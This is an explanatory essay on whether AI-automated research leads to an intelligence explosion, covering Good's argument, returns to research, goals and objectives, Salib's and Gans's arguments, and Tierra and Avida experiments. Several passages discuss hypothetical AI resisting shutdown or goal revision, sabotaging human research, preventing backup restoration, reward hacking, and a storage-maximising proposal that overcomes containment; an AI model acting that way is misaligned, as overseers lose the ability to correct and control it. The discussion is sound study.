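# Intelligence explosion or efficiency gains: whether AI that automates research improves itself recursively, and what goals that would take

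## What "intelligence explosion" and "efficiency gain" mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then does the same, so that progress keeps accelerating over many rounds. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. It became a practical question when AI companies began using their own systems to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next ones. Some observers expect this practice to lead to an intelligence explosion, while others expect faster and cheaper research in which people still choose the problems and judge the results. They disagree partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

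### Good's argument

The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

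The first three steps follow almost by definition. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, so it should be able to improve on their best work, which is itself. Good's abstract covers only these three steps. He added the fourth in the body of the paper, where he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not follow without more premises. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) opens its dated list of quotations with this passage.

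One of them is iteration, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good left this implicit. Another is about the size of the steps. David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper that Cunningham quotes, called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim and could be false. A designer who is 10% more able may face a problem that is 20% harder, because earlier designers took the easy improvements first. Each round also uses up time, chips and experiments, and nothing in Good's definitions limits how much. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", called the missing quantity "returns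 on cognitive reinvestment" and treated its size as an open problem.

A compiler thatops code for speed shows how the fourth step can fail while the third succeeds. Such a compiler rewrites code to run faster, and a programmer can apply it to its own code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an illustration in which the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The compiler does produce better versions of itself, but the first two gains multiply to about 24%, and the process stops soon after.

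### Recursive self-improvement and its grades

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the loop. Ord uses the term as broadly as he can. He includes loops in which people still do almost all the work and loops in which AI does all of it; systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build a separate successor; and loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Yampolskiy's definition is much stricter. The system must get "better at getting better", and in theory it escapes diminishing returns. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whose June 2026 text Cunningham also quotes, reserve the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

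The narrow definitions settle too much in advance. If a loop with diminishing returns does not count as recursive self-improvement, nobody can sensibly ask whether recursive self-improvement has diminishing returns. Ord's usage counts the compiler as recursive self-improvement and treats the intelligence explosion as a special case, leaving whether it exists as an empirical question.

In that sense, too, recursive self-improvement has plainly begun, and it has many precedents in the history of technology. Dean Ball, in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. "Strong recursion" would be a technology planning and carrying out the development of its successor on its own. Ball, who works at OpenAI and was writing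 in his own name, sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that an explosion is near, drew finer distinctions in a September 2026 guest essay for the economics blog Noahpinion, which describes five types. Type 1 is a productivity gain, in which AI makes human researchers and engineers faster. Types 2 to 4 cover increasing autonomy under diminishing returns, where the AI does more of the work but each further improvement is harder to achieve than the last. Type 5 is the runaway loop to superintelligence, which requires accelerating returns. Naam credits AI companies with real progress on Types 1 and 2, since their systems already help staff and their strong models can train and improve smaller ones. He finds no clear evidence of Type 3, though he notes some strong recent claims from Alibaba, and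 certainly none of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts that it would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

I find a scheme like this valuable because it separates the question of who does the research from whether the research gets easier. A company could hand every research job to AI and still have a loop that slows down because the problems keep getting harder. Ord's definition also allows for a loop that speeds up while people still do part of the work.

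### Two kinds of efficiency

An efficiency gain means getting the same output from less labour, time, money or computing power. Sceptics often use the phrase for what AI does in research, and it covers two different savings. AI can reduce the human labour needed for each result, so that an experiment that took a researcher a week to code and debug now takes a day. Research can also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, for example through a training method that produces an equally good model on half the chips, or a way to run the finished model at half the cost.

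The saving in labour need not lead to further savings. If an assistant cuts a week's work to a day, the work still takes a day until somebody builds a better assistant. Once AI systems do the research, however, a saving in computing power speeds up the search for more savings, because the AI researchers run on the same chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and they find a change that halves the computing power each one needs. The company can now run 2,000 without buying anything, and all 2,000 can look for the next saving. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in a passage that Cunningham reproduces, call the extreme case a "software-only singularity", which takes place on a fixed stock of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes this software loop alongside two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which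 AI and robots manufacture more of them. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires a training run rather than a new factory.

So an efficiency gain in the second sense, which one side offers as the modest alternative to an explosion, is what would drive the explosion the other side expects. The two sides disagree about how hard the second halving is compared with the first. Growth modellers measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Naam reckons that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

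In a model where AI only gets cheaper to run, the gain is more workers of the same ability, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also be used to make AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough by itself, since with present methods a system might still do poorly in fields where no algorithm can rate the answers.

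### One doubling or many

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a research programme. The table shows a programme's speed at the end of each year on three invented paths, as a multiple of its speed without AI. On the third path, the first doubling of speed takes a year, and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Progress in five years |
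|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 years' worth |
| A doubling every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 31 years' worth |
| Doublings at ever shorter intervals | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 | about 137 years' worth |

Without AI the programme would have made five years' worth of progress. The single doubling nearly doubles that and changes nothing else. The third path cannot continue past six years and eight months even in theory, because its intervals add up to that length and the speed would then be infinite. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord recounts, has the same shape. Its doublings come after two years, one year, half a year and so on, and it reaches infinity after four years. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects this literally to happen. One thing that could stop it is the *generation time*, the time that one round of the loop takes from an AI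 system to its successor, which would have to shrink towards zero.

Believers in a fast explosion predict the third path, at least until progress reaches some limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which AI first automates its own research and then transforms the world in less than a year. Sceptics such as Naam predict something nearer the first path, perhaps with further gains as better assistants arrive, each requiring more resources than the last.

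The yearly doubling lies between the camps, and how to classify it depends on its cause. If earlier rounds make later ones faster, the loop compounds, and a sustained run of doublings is an intelligence explosion even though each one still takes a year. If the speed doubles because the company keeps doubling its spending on chips, Yampolskiy does not count it as recursive self-improvement, since a system that merely acquires more memory has not become better at improving itself. Ball expects weak recursion to bring rapid, compounding growth, "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal".

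Early measurements would not distinguish these paths. All three have a speed of 2 after one year, and the last two are the same until the end of the third year. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. On its own, that estimate was consistent with every row of the table.

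A one-off gain can still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the dangers of an explosion. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### What does the steering

Any process of improvement needs something to determine what counts as better. A breeder who wants faster greyhounds times her young dogs over 500 metres, breeds from the quickest few, and does the same with their pups. A dog's *goal*, the thing it acts to bring about, is to catch the lure. The *objective*, the quantity the breeder set up the procedure to raise, is speed over 500 metres. Her *fitness function*, the rule that determines which dogs have offspring, selects the quickest few of each generation. The *evaluator*, which supplies the score,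 is the stopwatch and the person holding it.

The breed gets faster even though no dog cares about its time over 500 metres or about having faster grandchildren. Selecting for the score can also produce something the breeder didn't want. If some dogs tend to cut the corner and she selects only on time, she will breed dogs that cut the corner. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for raising the score without doing what the designers meant it to measure.

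An *open-ended goal* is one that can never be completed. A dog can complete the goal "run 500 metres in under thirty seconds", but not the goal "run faster". An *instrumental goal* is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a dog that wants the lure has an instrumental goal of getting out of the starting box. For an AI system, the standard example is staying in operation, which helps with most tasks.

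AI training has the same parts. Transformer compares the virtual environments in which companies train their models to video games, where the model tries enormous numbers of moves and learns from the points it wins. The points are the objective, and the game's scoring program is the evaluator. Whether the model comes to want points is a separate question, as it was with the dogs.

Research is harder to score than a game. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is more sceptical, arguing that something has to generate that signal and something has to change it. Ball suspects that people very often did the specifying for METR's well-specified tasks.

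A good score can steer improvement, but it does not make improvement compound. A breeder can use a stopwatch to select faster greyhounds, yet a faster greyhound does not make the next one easier to breed. An AI that does AI research might make the next improvement easier. What must steer the improvement (a goal of the system's own, the need to survive, or a score from outside) is therefore a separate question from whether the improvement compounds.

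## The argument that self-improvement needs an open-ended goal

An open-ended goal of an AI system's own might steer its self-improvement. A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, argues that AI systems will not improve themselves without end until they can follow such a goal. *The Continuity of Human Biology Amidst Technological Acceleration* calls open-ended goals "non-fixed" and achievable ones "fixed". On this account, human progress has continued because people pursue survival and reproduction, which nobody can finish. Making money under capitalism is another open-ended goal, since a firm could always earn more.

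### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Improvement needs a standard of "better". The post takes its definition of intelligence, the ability to reach a goal, from the book *Life 3.0*. An agent can therefore become more intelligent only relative to some goal.
2. An achievable goal provides that standard until the agent meets it. Afterwards the agent has no reason to act, and so no reason to get better at acting.
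3. A non-fixed goal never stops providing reasons. Intelligence helps with every goal, so an agent with any non-fixed goal always has a reason to improve itself.
4. People give present language models only achievable goals, such as answering a question or fixing a program.
5. Present models will therefore not improve themselves without end.

The first premise is hard to dispute, although the post only implies it. The fourth is weaker, because anyone can type "keep making this program faster" into a chat window, and that instruction has no end. The claim must be that no present model can follow it forever, which may well be true. In that case, the model lacks the ability to work for months without losing track of the task, and a different kind of goal would not give it that ability.

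According to the post, people are unlikely to install the missing goal on purpose, and a goal is more likely to emerge from the way the models are built. Installing one deliberately would require solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals its makers intend.

The argument consists of two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. The first is that any non-fixed goal is enough to make a capable agent improve itself. The second is that no achievable goal would be enough.

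### Endless goals with a ceiling

The post equates fixed goals with bounded utility functions and non-fixed goals with unbounded ones. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and it is bounded if its values never exceed some limit. But a goal can be endless even if its utility function is bounded.

An agent that values paperclips, the stock example in this literature, might get a utility of 1 − (1/2)ⁿ from *n* of them. One clip gives it 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. Each extra clip adds some utility, so the agent never finishes. But its utility can never reach 1, and after ten clips the most it could ever gain is less than 0.001. If making itself smarter would use up more utility than that, it has no reason to do so. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is also an endless goal, and a cheap thermostat achieves it almost as well as possible.

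A goal can also have a deadline but no maximum, such as "Score as many points as you can before noon."

Even an achievable goal can be hard to finish. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reports an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an AI told to make one million paperclips. If the AI reasons carefully, it will never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It might therefore keep making clips to be safe or, if the order was for exactly one million, devote more and more resources to recounting them. Premise 2 assumes that an agent knows when it has met its goal. The agent always has some small reason to count again if doing so has no downside for it, but it soon stops if there is one.

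### When the next upgrade pays

An agent's reason to improve itself depends on how much the next gain in ability is worth to it and how much it must give up to get it. Suppose an agent has a single task, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and succeeds with probability 0.6. It can give up 0.05 of value for an upgrade that raises the probability to 0.9, and then another 0.05 for one that raises it to 0.94.

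| Upgrades bought | Chance of success | Total cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The agent should buy one upgrade and stop. At that point it has not yet attempted the task and still has a one-in-ten chance of failing, so premise 2 is wrong about where the agent stops. The probability of success cannot exceed 1, so the most that further upgrades can add shrinks as the agent approaches certainty. The stopping point also depends on how much success is worth. If success were worth 100 and the price stayed at 0.05, the second upgrade would bring in 4, far more than its price.

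Now take an agent that wants to produce as much as possible over 1,000 days. It makes one unit a day, and it can stop work for ten days to double its productivity. With no upgrades it makes 1,000 units, with one it makes 1,980, and with two it makes 3,920. A further doubling pays whenever more than 20 days remain. The agent would therefore double its productivity 98 times and do all its producing in the last 20 days. (With no last day, the same rule would have it upgrade for ever and never make anything.)

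The post describes this kind of agent, and the agent's goal does keep giving it a reason to improve. But it completes 98 doublings only if each one takes ten days. If each takes twice as long as the one before (10 days, then 20, then 40), the agent stops after six, because the next would take longer than the time it has left, even though its goal is just as open-ended.

### Where else the reasons could come from

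Even if endless improvement needs an endless goal, the AI need not have that goal itself. A company that wants to earn more every year can give its model a finite job, such as cutting the cost of a training run by 5%, and give it another when that is done. The model needs no goal beyond the current job. Breeders similarly made greyhounds faster without the dogs having any such goal.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes this division of labour while arguing against an intelligence explosion. He points out that even when models train by playing against themselves or through simulated evolution, people define the search space, the fitness function and how variants can differ. This is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 were redesigning themselves for purposes of their own, but a poor reason to expect the process to stop, because people can continue it as long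 as they are willing to pay for it.

Science has a similar structure. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses what critics call the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a program could improve itself without limit, even though every such program so far had stopped improving. He found the scientific community the most compelling counterexample. Any one scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, but he saw no upper bound on what science as a whole could learn. Hall was writing about the capacity to learn, but the point also applies to goals, because each scientist finishes a thesis or an experiment and somebody else takes up the next question.

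If the company has the open-ended goal, people can end the process by not giving the AI its next job, but if the AI itself has the goal, they have to stop the AI.

Nobody has to think up each new task, either. "Beat the last model" is an achievable goal, and once a new model achieves it, that model becomes the one to beat. A few lines of code can issue the instruction, compare the scores and repeat the process. Some search methods have no target and reward only novelty.

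A defender of the post could reply that such a chain is a non-fixed goal cut into pieces, and the chain as a whole does have no end. But premise 3 was about an agent with reasons for improving itself, and the script that issues the instructions has no reasons or plans. If the script counts as having an open-ended goal, the argument shows only that endless improvement requires a process that does not end. A different weakness of the chain is that scores can keep rising without ever passing a limit, as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on never pass 1. Requiring each model to win by a fixed margin would rule this out, but the chain would then break the first time a model fell short.

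An agent might also improve itself to achieve a goal it can finish. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis, associated with Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that certain instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. The usual examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources and power. Self-improvement seems to be another, since a more capable agent does most things better. The post cites Bostrom to support its argument but applies his thesis only to open-ended goals, although the same reasoning also covers goals that can be finished.

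Suppose an agent's only goal is to prove one very hard theorem. Its chance of success is 1 in 1,024, success is again worth 1, and each upgrade doubles the chance but subtracts 0.05 from the agent's utility. The first upgrade alone is not worthwhile, because it subtracts 0.05 and raises the chance of success by only about 0.001. Ten upgrades subtract 0.50 but make success certain, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would improve itself ten times to prove one theorem. It would have no use for an eleventh upgrade, so the post is right that the process ends. However, an intelligence explosion needs many rounds of improvement, not infinitely many.

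Instrumental convergence shows that self-improvement is useful, but not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The second upgrade in the table, for example, is useful, but the agent should still turn it down. The thesis also assumes that the agent can plan its own improvement and has the opportunity to carry it out.

The last reply is a design for a machine. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that can rewrite itself. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, describe it as the most rigorous account of this kind of self-reference. It works as follows:

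1. The designer supplies a utility function and a set of axioms that describe that function, the hardware and all of the program's initial code.
2. One part of the program, the proof searcher, derives consequences from the axioms. It looks for a proof that some particular rewrite of the code would be useful, as measured by the utility function.
3. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

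The machine can rewrite its proof searcher, so it can improve how it improves itself. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

None of this requires an open-ended goal. Given the single task and the prices in the table, and axioms strong enough to establish those numbers, a Gödel machine would buy the first upgrade but find no proof that the second was worth buying. How far it improves itself depends on its utility function and on what it can prove. Requiring proof is a severe restriction in practice, because nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large neural network will make it better. Existing self-improving programs generally test changes against a score instead.

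### Why an AI might refuse to build a stronger one

An AI can therefore go through many rounds of improvement without an open-ended goal. Two authors have argued that an AI with such a goal might refuse to take part.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. The argument has three premises: a highly capable AI could have any goal at all, most goals give it a reason to seek resources and resist being switched off, and alignment is hard. None of these premises depends on who built the AI, so Salib concludes that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor faces the same danger its human makers did. He uses "fearing" and "wanting" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

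Salib considers several ways the AI could solve this by passing its own goal on to its successor, and finds problems with each. Suppose a paperclip AI's objective gives it credit only for the clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that objective would get credit only for its own clips, so the first AI would face a stronger competitor for the same steel.

The AI could instead connect both systems to a shared objective. That helps only if the AI's goal matches the objective, and the two may differ. Training rewards anything that reliably accompanies the objective, so an AI trained to make paperclips may have come to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be better at making paperclips but very bad by the standards of an AI that values bending.

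Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* and have observed it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, they rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, where it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. To pass on the goals it really has, an AI would have to find them among its billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to do that.

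Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning their successors. If they can align successors before they recognise the risk, nothing makes them pause. If they recognise the risk first, they wait until they have solved alignment. If they can improve themselves first and recognise the risk next, they improve for a while and then stop. He expects recognition to come first because it is the easiest of the three. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. A handful of AIs might also agree on a halt more easily than rival countries would, and they might sabotage human research to enforce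 it.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had reached a narrower conclusion six years earlier with a formal model. In his model, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paperclip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. Such a specialist would use everything it had to gain more power, including whatever it took from the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI would then make no clips, whereas it would make some without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

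The AI in Gans's model does switch on AIs that specialise in research. They do not accumulate power, so it can keep control of them by withholding resources. This result is much weaker than a general refusal to self-improve, because the AI turns down power but still accepts better technology.

Whether an AI should refuse also depends on its goal, which is awkward for Salib's argument. Suppose each successor doubles output and has a 90% chance of keeping the original goal, and a successor with a different goal produces nothing the original values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can expect 1.8 times as many if it builds a successor, so it builds one, and the same calculation applies to each later successor. After ten successors, the chance that the goal has survived is about 35%, but the expected output is 357 times the original. An agent with a single task and a 0.9 chance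 of success has no such reason to build a successor. Even if the successor were certain to succeed when it tried, there is a 10% chance that it would not attempt the task, so the overall chance of success would still be 0.9. On these numbers, an open-ended goal makes an agent more willing to risk building a successor. But Salib thinks the chance of keeping the goal is low. If it were 1%, only a successor more than a hundred times as productive would be worth building.

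Some improvements put the goal at little risk. An AI could run on faster chips, use better tools, or rewrite its code to give the same results in less time. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe, but replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice, and that a system running much faster might begin to behave differently. The first objection does not apply to software changes, which an AI could test on a small copy of itself while keeping a backup of the original. However, a successor with new goals would have a reason to prevent anyone from restoring that backup.

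Another answer is that improvement need not produce a separate agent. Gans says his result would not hold for a single integrated AI that could keep learning while committing its future self to its original goal, but he leaves open whether such an AI is possible. The Gödel machine is an example in theory, because every rewrite must be an improvement according to its existing utility function. A present-day neural network has no explicit utility function to preserve, so it could not have the same guarantee.

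People may also be the ones who decide whether to build a successor. Salib's argument covers systems that act rationally on their goals, and he exempts tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals. A model can write code or generate training data for the next one because somebody asked it to, without considering whether its successor will share its goals. Salib also acknowledges that people may keep developing AI whatever the AIs prefer, and that they tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He thinks this gives AIs a motive to obstruct research. It could equally give them a motive to speed it up, since an AI that expects people to replace it anyway loses little by building a successor that might share its goal.

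Any such pause would last only until an AI learned to align its successors with itself, which it could do without being aligned with people.

### Systems that revise their own goals

Salib and Gans both treat losing the original goal as the outcome to avoid. Hegelich and colleagues argue that a system must be able to change its goals to remain open-ended. They use the term "proxy teleology" for cases where people supply the task, the reward or the prompt, so the purpose comes from outside the system. They think such a system may reason brilliantly but will eventually reach a limit.

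Their argument for the limit starts from the claim that a purpose determines which of the signals reaching a system are relevant, and so what it can learn from. They assume that more experience never makes performance worse and that performance on a fixed purpose has an upper bound. A quantity that never falls and never passes a bound must settle towards some value, so performance levels off however much computing power the system has. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption. That assumption holds for the agent with a single task, whose chance of success cannot exceed 1. The agent that maximises output has no such bound unless something outside its goal imposes one. The argument therefore shows that performance levels off for bounded purposes, but leaves open whether every fixed purpose is bounded.

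Hegelich and colleagues say a system can get past the limit only by adopting a purpose that makes relevant something all its earlier purposes ignored. Narrowing an old purpose cannot do this, and a finite list of purposes eventually runs out of new combinations, so the system needs new concepts. They borrow an example about monkeys that are physically able to make fire by striking stones together, but have no idea that this could happen or that fire would be worth having. Reordering the monkeys' existing values would never get them to try.

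The Gödel machine cannot make this kind of change, because it must justify any new utility function by the old one. Hegelich and colleagues replace the proof with two weaker conditions. The new system must be able to represent the old one's reasoning, and it must settle at least one question that the old one could not. Several candidates may meet both conditions, and nothing in the old system determines which to adopt. Hegelich and colleagues think a system should be able to examine and revise its goals, not that it should constantly replace them. They prove that a fixed, closed system cannot produce new information indefinitely, so they look to groups of differing agents with a lasting shared memory rather than a single machine. Their proposal resembles Hall's scientific community, where the open-endedness belongs to the group.

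An open-ended goal makes a system less stable. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a new framework may not resolve the problem that prompted it, or may introduce new contradictions. They also consider it a failure when the values of a population of agents converge, because the agents then have less to learn from one another. A company that wants each new model to keep the last one's values would consider that convergence a success.

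Revisable goals also make Salib's problem worse. An AI with a fixed goal can refuse to build a successor that might not share it. An AI that revises its own goals may lose them without building anything, so its present goals give it a reason to resist the revision. Keeping a record of the old goals would not be enough to protect them, because Hegelich and colleagues do not require a new framework to preserve the meaning of what it keeps from the old one. An AI could keep the sentence "do not harm people" through every revision and still end up with a different idea of what counts as harm.

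## Survival as an objective: evolutionary theory and artificial-life experiments

A system that revises its own goals may lose them, and a system that works to a score needs someone to supply it. Survival seems to avoid both difficulties. Checking whether a program still exists takes no expert judgment, and the same test applies in every environment, whereas a score for chess is no use in a chemistry laboratory. Survival is also never finished, which is why the LessWrong post discussed above counts it among the open-ended goals behind human progress. Evolution is a precedent, since it got from self-copying molecules to people without anyone to design them or score the results.

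### Replacing correctness with survival

*A System For Evolving Increasingly General Artificial Intelligence From Current Technologies*, a proposal posted on an online forum, turns this case into a design. It defines intelligence as the ability to survive. The usual measure is whether a system solves problems correctly, which requires somebody to know the correct answers. A program that dies learns nothing from its death, so the proposal uses a stand-in for survival, the amount of storage space the program occupies. Data stored in two places is more likely to exist in six months than data stored in one. The program would try variations on its code, keep the ones that gained it space, and reuse them on similar problems. Any change that gains space counts as correct by definition, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each task.

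The proposal also gives a mathematical reason for such a measure. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language cannot contain a correct definition of its own truth. From this, the proposal concludes that nothing inside a system can accurately assess it, since a program would have to be more advanced than itself to judge its own performance.

Tarski's theorem shows that in a language that can express arithmetic, no formula picks out all and only the language's true sentences. A program can measure an improvement without such a formula, and the part that checks the work can be simpler than the part that does it. For example, a sorting program can time itself on a thousand lists, make a change, time itself again and check that every list is still in order. A program that factorises large numbers can check its answers by multiplying, which is far easier than finding the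 factors.

If the theorem did rule out self-measurement, measuring storage space would not avoid the problem, because the code that counts occupied space is as much a part of the program as code that reads a clock. The argument still supports the claim that a system needs a measure its own evaluations cannot alter, but a clock provides one as well as a disk does.

The proposal's argument for an intelligence explosion is that each solved problem should make later ones easier. Its illustration is an eight-by-eight grid where black squares stand for skills the program already has. When the program has one skill, the next square, chosen at random, has an 8 in 63 chance of touching a black one, and when it has two, the chance is 16 in 62. But nine well-placed black squares are enough to touch every other square, so after that each new skill is next to an old one and the advantage stops growing.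 The program still learns one skill a round, so the grid illustrates a learner that starts slowly and then keeps a steady pace.

A commenter objected that the scheme looked very susceptible to "Goodharting". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and a program can easily gain storage space without becoming any cleverer. The proposer assumed that a bigger program must be a smarter one, yet also wanted the program to fill spare room with duplicate records. Asked about safety, the proposer agreed that the result would be "insanely dangerous", because it would amount to an AI for hacking, but argued that somebody less well-meaning would otherwise build it first. The reply was that the builder's good intentions make no difference if the AI destroys everybody, and that people create a race by believing they are in one.

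The danger comes from the objective. A program that gains from occupying storage also gains from occupying other people's storage, and it loses whenever an operator deletes it. The proposal includes a sealed network and a means of paralysing the program, but both count as barriers to expansion under its own objective, which rewards the program for overcoming such barriers.

### A selection effect, an instrumental goal and a final goal

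People use the word "survival" for three different things, and the case for the proposal depends on mixing them.

Survival can be a *selection effect*, which requires no goal. For example, the old stone bridges still standing are sturdy because the flimsy ones fell down. Survival can also be an instrumental goal, as when an agent keeps itself running so that it can prove a theorem. A designer could also try to make survival a final goal, which the system would pursue for its own sake.

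The evidence from biology concerns the effects of selection. More intelligent animals sometimes left more offspring, but bacteria, which have no intelligence, survive in far greater numbers. This evidence doesn't show what a program with survival as its final goal would do, and such a program might do very little. Suppose each copy of the program is stored on its own disk, and each disk has a one-in-ten chance of failing within a year, independently of the others. The program survives the year with probability 0.9 if it has one copy, 0.99 with two, and 0.999 with three. A fourth copy adds less than 0.001. A program whose only goal was to exist next year would make a few backups and then avoid risks, including the risk of rewriting itself.

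Survival is therefore a goal that never ends but has a maximum, like keeping a room at 20 degrees. The storage space a program occupies can grow until it fills all the storage there is, so the proposal's program would keep expanding, and space is a bad measure of survival. Rewarding a program for occupying space need not give it the goal of surviving or of taking up more space.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray studied the selection effect with programs that had no goals. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. Simulating the computer was a safety measure, because programs that evolve in the code of real computers might become viruses that are hard to eradicate, whereas programs on a simulated computer are only data.

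A run began with a single 80-instruction program in a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. The program could only copy itself. The system gave each program small slices of processor time in turn. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Random changes to the code produced variation. Ray wrote no fitness function. He argued that selection by a designer's criteria could never be as creative as natural selection, because freely evolving programs find ways of exploiting one another that nobody would have thought of.

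Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. In one case, a single altered bit made a program miscalculate its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying code but could run a neighbour's, and it multiplied quickly because it was short. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions then overcame that resistance. Next came "hyper-parasites", which used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. Social programs of 61 instructions followed, which could reproduce only next to their own kind. After them came cheats of 27 instructions, which inserted themselves between two social programs and took over execution as it passed from one to the other.

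Whether the programs kept growing depended heavily on how Ray divided processor time among them. Equal slices favour short programs, which finish copying themselves sooner, and under this selection for small size the code shrank. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In other runs, slices grew in proportion to a program's length, so length gave no advantage or disadvantage. Programs in those runs stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. They had grown no further when the longest run ended at 2.86 billion. When the slices favoured long programs, length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, although in one run it passed 23,000.

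Length is a crude guide to complexity. One evolved program had 36 instructions, less than half as many as the ancestor, but copied three instructions on each pass of its copying loop where the ancestor copied one. Human programmers use the same technique. Longer programs also have more places where a copying error can occur. Two communities died out after their programs had become about ten times as long while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

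Thomas Ray called the evolution in Tierra open-ended, but later writers disagreed. *Computational Life* (2024) describes "limited but interesting dynamics", and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that systems like Tierra did not support open-ended evolution. Tierra's evolution plateaued, which supports the later writers, though runs on the computers of 1991 were too short to settle the matter. The programs became more varied and used trickier methods, but they still only copied code.

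### Avida

Avida is a similar system in which researchers can also reward programs for doing something useful. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study how evolution produces features too complicated to arise in one step. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not do any logic. A program that evolved to perform any of nine logic functions ran faster and so reproduced faster. Each of the two easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32.

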